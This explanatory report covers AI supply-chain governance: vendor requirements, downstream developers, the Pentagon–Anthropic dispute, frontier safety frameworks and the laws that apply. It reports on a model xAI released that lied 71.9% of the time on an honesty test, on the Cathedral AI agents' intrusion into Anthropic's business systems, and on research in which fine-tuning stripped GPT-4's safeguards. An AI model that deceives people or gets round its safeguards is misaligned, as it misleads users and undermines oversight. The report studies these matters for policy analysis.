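Microsoft's supplier programme covers many of the vendors that help it develop AI. Microsoft classes information about the development or testing of its products as highly confidential, and a firm that handles such information on its own systems generally needs outside assurance. If the firm works entirely inside Microsoft's network, self-attestation is usually enough, presumably because Microsoft controls the systems there. Section K, which covers AI systems, probably doesn't apply to a firm that only labels data by hand, since that firm doesn't provide one. The programme would protect the data in the firm's care, but it wouldn't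 show whether the labels were accurate.

Microsoft's rules can't be taken as typical of the whole industry. Contracts between AI developers and their vendors are often private, so a developer that publishes nothing about its vendors may still hold them to strict requirements.

An incident in October 2026 shows why these vendors matter. Cathedral, a security start-up, said that its AI agents had broken into systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) and *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (Europa Press, 2026) report that the agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic used. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways into Anthropic's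 sales, human resources and IT systems. Cathedral said they reached salary records and internal messages.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. The company said the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no source code, conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to AiSeek's news summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

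Each company has an interest in its version, since Cathedral works in security and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. But both companies agree that outsiders reached internal information. An AI developer can therefore protect its models well and still expose its customers and staff through the software it uses to run its business.

It is unclear from the intrusion what Anthropic's contracts required of its software vendors, or whether any vendor had breached them. Requirements like those in Section K might not have helped, because they apply to AI systems, and ordinary sales or payroll software may not contain any. General security requirements are more relevant, but a vendor with an ISO 27001 certificate can still sell software with an undiscovered flaw.

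A developer may also have less power over its software vendors than Microsoft has over a 12-person supplier. A vendor with thousands of customers can refuse to change its contract for one of them, even a very large one. Even without the vendor's agreement, the developer could reduce the damage from a flaw in the software by storing less information in it and limiting which other systems it can reach.

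## AI providers' terms for firms that build on their models

Suppose a four-person firm rents a large developer's AI model on standard terms to build a homework tutor for 12-year-olds. The large developer is the provider, and it runs the model on its own servers. The small firm is the downstream developer. It writes the instructions that make the model act as a tutor, adds school material and builds the app. The children are the end users, and the app sends every question they type to the provider's servers.

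The term "downstream developer" has no agreed definition. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts only firms that modify a model, for example by training it further. This excludes firms that use a model unchanged, though they also have to accept the provider's terms. Even the narrower group is probably large. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year.

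### How a provider controls what others build

A provider's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic, for example, does not allow anyone to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

A provider can allow a sensitive use on extra conditions. For example, its terms might require a children's tutoring firm to check users' ages, filter the answers, tell children that they are talking to a machine and report serious incidents. If a rival provider banned products for children altogether, the firm couldn't switch to it, even if the rival's model were cheaper.

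Other limits are built into the model, which the provider has trained to refuse certain requests. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes these controls as layers. The provider sets the basic limits, the downstream developer adds rules for its business, and users add their own preferences. A supplier can sign Microsoft's AI requirements and then ignore them, but the tutoring firm gets the trained refusals even if nobody there has read the usage policy.

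The provider can also check the requests that reach its servers for misuse, and few buyers can monitor a supplier that closely. But the provider sees only the messages, not the rest of the product, so it may never notice that the tutor's age check is a box that any child can tick. In the supplier's-choice model, the chance of getting caught (d) would be fairly high for forbidden content and low for duties that the firm carries out in its own app.

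A provider that finds a violation can cut off the firm's access, but a firm can also lose access without breaking any rule. In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the researcher Benjamin Laufer in Fast Company Middle East.

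### What comes with the model and what doesn't

The tutoring firm benefits from the provider's safety training and general tests without paying for a safety team of its own. If the provider has a frontier safety framework, the firm also benefits from the tests for severe risks. But the provider can't anticipate every product that somebody will build on its model. Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes, whose maker still has to validate it in a clinical setting, arrange human review and monitor its errors. The tutoring firm has similar work to do:

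- test the tutor on real homework questions, in the language that children use
- decide when an adult should step in, for example if a child mentions being hurt
- track the tutor's mistakes once children are using it, and correct them
- test again whenever the firm or the provider changes something
- carry out any duties in the provider's terms, such as age checks

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this work developers do in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each and surveyed another 86. They also compared the developers' concerns with 874 failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. The study covered ordinary software built on existing models and left out fields such as aviation, where strict safety engineering is already required.

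Developers were generally well aware of risks such as data leaks, biased answers and misuse. They were worse at acting on them, especially early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. Some monitored their systems, added technical safeguards or consulted experts, but not systematically, and how thorough they were varied a lot. A poor choice of model is hard to make up for later, because the firm can't easily find the weaknesses it has inherited from the model.

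These results rely largely on developers' own accounts. Developers who agree to an hour-long interview about AI failures may also think about them more than most, so other developers' practices could be worse.

Developers reported a lack of concrete guidance as their main obstacle, along with poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge. Gao and colleagues consider existing policies and standards, including ISO 42001, too general to guide developers' daily work. They recommend a practical checklist that researchers and policymakers would keep up to date. If developers already know the risks but not how to address them, stricter terms alone may achieve little, much as tighter enforcement did not improve the poorly managed factories in Bangladesh.

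### Failures that a separate check of each part can miss

A firm that checks every component may still miss a problem that appears only when the components work together. Neumann and Singh use the term "cascade" for component effects that build on one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An AI service rented from another company processes all this and flags a mental health crisis. The chatbot responds with crisis advice, and the company files a formal report, though the employee may only have been briefly stressed.

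Each component could have passed its own test, with the fault arising only when they were combined. Suppose the crisis detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages when an auditor tests it alone, but 5% when the database adds notes about late nights. If employees send 2,000 ordinary messages a month, the auditor would expect 20 false alarms and the company would get 100, even if the database is as accurate as its maker promised.

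An auditor could instead test the finished chatbot. The test would show that the chatbot raises too many alarms, but not necessarily why or which company should fix it. Each company usually sees and controls only its own components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found that model providers and the firms that integrate their models rarely worked together to trace the full supply chain.

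Neumann and Singh's argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often cascades cause harm. They want audits of combined systems in addition to tests of models. Their argument also shows a limit of the certificates and assessments that buyers ask for. If the database, the detector and the chatbot came from three suppliers, the company could still get its 100 false alarms even if all three were certified.

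### When the firm modifies the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. The tutoring firm might fine-tune its model on thousands of good explanations of fractions. This can weaken the model's original safeguards, even if nobody intends it. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less safe. If this happened to the firm's tutor, it would refuse fewer dangerous requests even as it got better at teaching fractions, and the provider's published test results would no longer describe it.

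Other developers remove safeguards on purpose, and research suggests they can do so fairly cheaply while keeping most of the model's abilities. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the company's own fine-tuning service until it acted on harmful instructions. A provider can therefore miss a harmful modification even when it runs the model on its own servers.

A modification can also increase risk by making the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which most of the techniques improved a model's test results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If a provider judged a model safe partly because it couldn't do something dangerous, a downstream developer could give it that ability on a small budget.

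Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of downstream modifications causing concrete harm. Causation is hard to prove, and journalists rarely report whether the model had been modified. People have used modified image generators to make more realistic deepfakes, but it is often unclear whether a particular harmful image came from a modified generator.

### Models that anyone can download

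Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run a copy on their own computers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see how other people use their copies or switch those copies off, so its usage policy works much like a supplier code without audits.

The downstream developer gains some independence. If the homework tutor ran on a downloaded model, a withdrawal like the one in June 2026 would not affect it. Access to the weights also makes it easier for the firm to examine the effects of its own modifications. But a firm with four employees may lack the skills to do so, and it no longer has a provider watching for misuse. Neumann and Singh also point out that even when a model's weights are public, the filters, databases and other services around it can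 still be hidden from everyone except the companies that run them.

### What EU law asks of each firm

The EU's AI Act puts separate legal duties on model providers and on companies that build applications such as customer service chatbots. The provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that build on it. If the model poses what the law calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattacks. The documentation should help with one of the problems that developers described to Gao and colleagues, but a small firm still has to understand it and test its own product.

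A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can in principle become the provider of a new model and take on a provider's duties. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office expects this to happen to very few downstream developers.

The three researchers compare several ways to deal with the rest. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them test modified models for dangerous capabilities and report incidents. But there are thousands of these developers, from individuals to multinationals, and the burden would be heaviest for the smallest. A government could instead require providers to limit modifications. This involves fewer companies, but no provider can foresee every modification, and a cautious provider might forbid harmless ones too. A government could also issue voluntary guidance or clarify who is liable for damage, but these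 measures may not be enough.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both providers and downstream developers, and some duties for providers. They would regulate downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This would spare the tutoring firm most of the paperwork, but it relies on the provider's safeguards still working after the firm modifies the model.

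### Whether a duty on one firm makes the other do less

A duty on one firm can also change how much the other invests in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a mathematical model of one provider and one downstream developer. In the model, a regulator may first set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both, and the firms always comply. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. The provider builds in some safety, the downstream developer adds more, and either can walk away if it would lose money.

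In the simplest version, revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product, and the cost of adding safety rises ever more steeply. Let p be the safety the provider builds in and s the safety of the final product. With an equal split of revenue and the simplest possible numbers, the profits are:

- provider: s/2 − p²
- downstream developer: s/2 − (s − p)²

Each firm pays the whole cost of the safety it adds but gets only half of the extra revenue. Without any rule, each therefore adds only 0.25, and the final product has a safety level of 0.5. The table compares this with a weak rule for the downstream developer alone and with stricter rules for both firms.

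| | No rule | Final product must reach 0.4 | Provider must reach 0.5 and final product 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider adds | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Downstream developer adds | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Downstream developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The weak rule requires less safety than the product already had, yet it makes the product less safe. The provider now knows that the downstream developer must reach a safety level of 0.4 whatever the provider does, so it stops investing in safety and still collects half of the revenue. The downstream developer loses most of its profit.

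In this example, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the provider would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum of 0.6 makes the product safer, but the provider then adds only about 0.05, just enough to keep the downstream developer, who earns nothing, from leaving.

Rules for both firms work better because they make each firm's promise credible. Both would gain if each added 0.5, but without a legal minimum, a downstream developer that had promised to do so would earn more by going back to 0.25 once the provider had paid for its share.

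Laufer and colleagues proved that, given costs of this shape, for every split that gives both firms part of the revenue there is some weak rule that backfires. They also found the effect in simulations where firms invest in both performance and safety. The paper studies incentives and doesn't measure the effect of any actual law.

The same reasoning might apply to voluntary rules. When Microsoft requires firms that deploy another company's AI to get an assessment, the AI's provider could in theory put less effort into safety. But one buyer's rule is unlikely to change how a large provider trains its models, because most of the provider's revenue comes from other customers.

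Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no backfiring in a newer model, where one provider serves several competing firms. Only those firms bear the losses from accidents, such as damage to their reputation, but the provider can charge them more for a safer AI model. Safety comes from training examples, and each new example helps less than the one before. A firm's own examples help it more than the provider's do, because they are about its product.

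In Tsoy's model, a firm may do less when the provider does more, but total safety never falls as a result. Suppose each firm finds it worthwhile to reach the safety that 300 of its own examples would give. If the provider's work is worth 100 examples, the firm adds 200. If the provider's work is worth 200, the firm adds only 100 and the total stays the same. Once the provider's work is worth more than 300, the firm adds nothing and the total rises.

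A legal minimum at or below 300 changes nothing, because the firms would reach that level anyway. A higher minimum makes the firms do more, and the provider does no less than before.

Tsoy attributes the weak rule's backfiring in the earlier paper to that paper's cost assumptions and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Much seems to depend on whether a downstream firm makes up for a provider that does less. In Tsoy's model, the firm does so even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the provider nothing new to exploit. In the earlier model without regulation, the downstream firm adds the same amount however little the provider has done.

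Gao and colleagues found that practices varied widely and were weakest when developers chose an AI model. This suggests that many real firms don't reliably make up for what a provider leaves out, which makes backfiring more plausible for them. But a firm that pays little attention to an AI model's weaknesses may not fully comply with a new rule either, and both theoretical models assume perfect compliance.

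Tsoy's model also suggests that a provider may invest too little in safety even if no rule backfires. Making the shared AI model safer helps all its customers, and together they would be willing to pay for it. But each negotiates its own fee, so the provider isn't paid for the full benefit. A moderate minimum safety requirement for the provider can fix this, while a very strict one could drive it out of the market. These results concern everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. The firms in Tsoy's model are identical, so it can't show whether small firms would bear more of the cost than large ones.

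### When the customer is the Pentagon

A powerful customer can try to remove a provider's limits. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", according to the local radio station WFMD. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. It said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans would violate their fundamental rights.

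The Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who may rule out these uses than about the uses themselves. The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

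In late February and early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

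Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim", struck down one designation, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

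On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply chain risk under the law by openly enforcing limits on the use of its product, ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

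On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

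The two rulings together appear to let a small defence subcontractor that builds on Claude use it for civilian work, but not under the defence contracts that the surviving designation covers. A large contractor that doesn't want to check which work the designation covers could tell its suppliers not to use Claude at all, much as some contractors apply the defence security rules to firms that may not need to follow them.

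Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic had enough other customers to keep its limits and go to court. A small AI developer that earned most of its revenue from one government department would find it much harder to do either.

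## Frontier safety frameworks at smaller AI developers

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, which covers severe risks from a developer's most capable models. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published one. Some of them were far behind the leading laboratories, and no buyer had required them to publish a framework.

### From one policy to twelve

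METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must be able to block such requests and protect the model's weights from theft. OpenAI published one later in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

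At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, G42, Cohere, Naver and Magic. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

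*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted thirteen frameworks because it included one from Shanghai AI Lab, which had not signed the Seoul pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) still gave a total of twelve in early 2026, so the spread seems to have slowed.

### Why developers published without a buyer's demand

The Seoul pledge had a deadline of February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks that month, and xAI published a draft, which suggests that the pledge influenced them. But signatories faced no penalty for breaking it, and almost a third of them published nothing.

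Some developers probably also copied others, as mimetic pressure would predict. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", and credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. Anthropic has an interest in taking the credit, but the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, offers slight evidence of copying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Naver promised to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also had a three-month interval, and a sixfold safety margin for scaling up its models. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Naver's framework still had the three-month interval, which makes sense if Naver borrowed from the early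 version.

A developer with no policy team can also start from an example framework or get outside help. METR's *Published company policies* offers examples, including one for "pre-frontier" AI, though METR doesn't present them as recommendations. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, helped G42 write its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include the largest American developers, publishes technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice.

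Expected laws better explain the large developers' frameworks. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The American laws exempt companies with low revenue, so they gave small developers much less reason to write a framework. Legislators had taken the idea of a mandatory framework largely from the voluntary ones.

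### G42's framework compared with Anthropic's

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is not a small company, but it isn't among the leading developers of AI models. The table compares G42's framework, which SaferAI and METR examined in 2025, with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | G42 | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Helping a person with introductory biology to develop a biological weapon, helping to design more damaging ones, or helping with cyberattacks | Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, replacing scarce experts in making new ones, sabotage by AI systems, or automating research |
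| Tests | Internal report on results at least every six months | Public risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
| Security | Stricter protection for more capable models, up to making theft by states or organised crime highly unlikely | At least its current protections; security against state attackers is a recommendation for the whole industry |
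| If a model crosses a threshold | Stronger safeguards, and conditions for halting development or release | Specific safeguards or research projects for each threshold; the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether to proceed |
| Outside review | Yearly audit of whether G42 follows the framework, and expert advice when G42 considers it appropriate | Roughly yearly review of whether Anthropic follows its procedures, and independent review of some risk reports |

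Anthropic and G42 describe almost the same biological threat, a beginner who becomes dangerous with a model's help. Anthropic covers more risks and publishes more of its results, but G42 appears to promise more on security, since Anthropic recommends protection against state attackers but doesn't commit to it unilaterally.

G42's promise may cost it much less than the same promise would cost a leading laboratory. Suppose the promised security costs $50 million, and a company must provide it only if its models reach a certain capability. A developer with a one-in-fifty chance of reaching it faces an expected cost of $1 million, while a leading laboratory that is almost sure to reach it faces nearly the whole $50 million. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they feel less pressure to carry them out.

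Both companies promise regular outside reviews, but Anthropic's covers procedures and not whether the safeguards work. An independent expert must review Anthropic's risk report only if one of its models has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its board, can also request a review.

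Other small developers adapted the idea in different ways. Magic, which develops AI for writing code, described four threats and promised to develop detailed tests before releasing frontier coding models. It therefore published its thresholds before it had a complete way to tell whether a model had crossed them.

Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, focused its safety framework on malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. It declined to cover nuclear weapons or self-replicating AI because it considered the research on those risks immature. A developer whose models are well behind the frontier may do more good by preventing insecure code than by planning for self-replication, but it still needs some tests to know that its models are that far behind.

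### SaferAI's grades

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 criteria, such as whether a company defines how much risk it will accept. They adapted the criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and weighted it by importance within its area. The four areas, which count equally, are identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% respectively, and its average of 34% was the highest.

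| Developers | Overall scores | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| The five leading developers | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% | 25% |
| Other large technology companies | Microsoft 18%, Amazon 18%, Nvidia 16% | 17% |
| Smaller model developers | G42 24%, Magic 11%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 13% |

Without G42, which had SaferAI's help, the smaller developers' average falls to 10%. But the leading developers' scores are also low. Most frameworks use terms such as "severe" risk without defining them, and none states how likely a severe harm must be for the company to consider it unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that the benchmark is deliberately demanding and that AI companies have had little time to develop these practices.

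A company that copied the best existing practice on all 65 criteria would score 51%, compared with the median of 18%. For 24 of the criteria, the best practice came from outside the five leading developers, so they could also improve their frameworks by imitating others. For example, only G42 had a formal risk committee of senior managers, and Naver gave the final decision on risks to its board or the board's risk committee.

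Cohere came last overall, but it scored highest for explaining how it decides which risks matter most. The overall score is hard to interpret for a small developer because a framework that fits the company's own products can lose points for leaving out risks that matter more for a leading laboratory.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, shortly before Anthropic published its framework, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

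*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them from what each of the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

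Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than a year to publish something. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4%. The seventh, the start-up Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. Forum membership therefore fits the scores better than signing date does. Size alone doesn't explain the scores either, since Apple came last.

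Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the July group's higher scores are weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. Similarly, good ratings among a retailer's suppliers don't show that the retailer improved them.

The commitments also suited some companies poorly. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but several signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for companies with different roles.

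### Grading what companies publish

Both studies grade public documents, which may favour companies with larger policy staffs. SaferAI gave Amazon its highest score for security measures partly because Amazon described them over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards. A ten-person developer could protect its model weights carefully, write nothing about it and score zero. Some companies may also keep quiet about security to avoid helping attackers.

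Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate companies that don't disclose their safety practices, but argue that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a developer to its promises, and outsiders can't do that with practices they don't know about. This is a fair reason to give such a company a lower score for transparency, but a buyer or regulator shouldn't conclude from the score that its models are unsafe.

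A detailed document can also make a company look safer than it is. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

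*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent auditors to see confidential records, interview staff and check developers' claims. Auditors could then find good practices that a company never described and bad ones that it hid. Small developers would need audits they could afford, or they would face the same problem as the machine shop that cannot pay for its defence security assessment.

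### When one developer's weak safeguards lower another's

Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six companies, all large, explicitly or implicitly take competitors' models into account. These provisions may let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its safety restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that considered other companies' models in some way. They may have copied the idea or reached it separately under the same competitive pressure.

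OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. To relax its safeguards, the company must confirm that a competitor's model is dangerous and lacks comparable safeguards, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

One reasonable argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on a model may achieve little and drive away customers if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an equally capable model. But this assumes that attackers know about the model with weaker safeguards and can easily switch to it. They might instead use the more famous model they already have, or combine the two.

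The argument is even weaker for accidents. Suppose a large company's model has strong safeguards and gives dangerous health advice once per million conversations, while a smaller competitor's model has weak safeguards and does so five times per million. If the large company's model has 100 million conversations a day and the competitor's has 10 million, together they give 150 dangerous answers a day. If the large company then adopts its competitor's weaker safeguards, the total rises to 550.

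Developers also know little about one another's safeguards, so a company could relax its own because it is mistaken about another's. Even when companies judge accurately, small increases in risk can add up. If six companies in turn each raise the total risk by 5%, an increase each considers small, the total ends up 34% higher.

A small developer can influence the large ones. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could set the baseline for the industry. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, allows weaker security for a model if others at least as capable are publicly available with weaker protection. A start-up that released a capable model with weak protection could give a much larger company a reason to lower its standards, even without a contract between them.

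### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0 of the policy. It now lists what it will do regardless of its competitors, and separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards.

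One reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that some safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and more capable models are available by the time such studies finish.

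In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change he led, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though people could easily get the impression that the policy bound the company. According to Gallagher, he also described "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting to them could force an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

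Anthropic replaced the implied pause with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. The goals are not firm commitments, and the company grades its own progress.

Gallagher expects the rest of the industry to follow if even the most safety-conscious developer reduces its commitments, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their frameworks without adding similar reports. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. They came to view the change more positively than they did at first.

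The critics are right that a public promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. It is less clear whether other developers will copy the revision. By July 2026 the five large developers had published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides.

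Some developers weakened their promises before Anthropic did. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. A month later, Google DeepMind removed some precise thresholds, including one set at a doubling in the speed of AI research. Neither could have been copying Anthropic's 2026 revision, although both may have faced the same competitive pressure.

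Some provisions of Anthropic's current policy could also strengthen safeguards. If the company has a clear lead in highly capable AI, it promises to delay development or release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Williams and Freund also welcome its commitment to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards when the cost is comparable.

### Which developers the laws cover

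California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Both laws cover only developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

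The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations and has no revenue test. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate and secure them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The EU's AI Office can also apply these duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough. Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a safety framework.

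The table applies these thresholds to four invented developers that offer their models in all three places.

| Training computation | Yearly revenue | Framework required in California and New York | Stricter EU duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | No | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| 5 × 10^24 | $50 million | No | Only if the AI Office designates the model |

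As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded from those estimates that the California law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. The law may cover more firms, since Anthropic has also published a document to comply with it.

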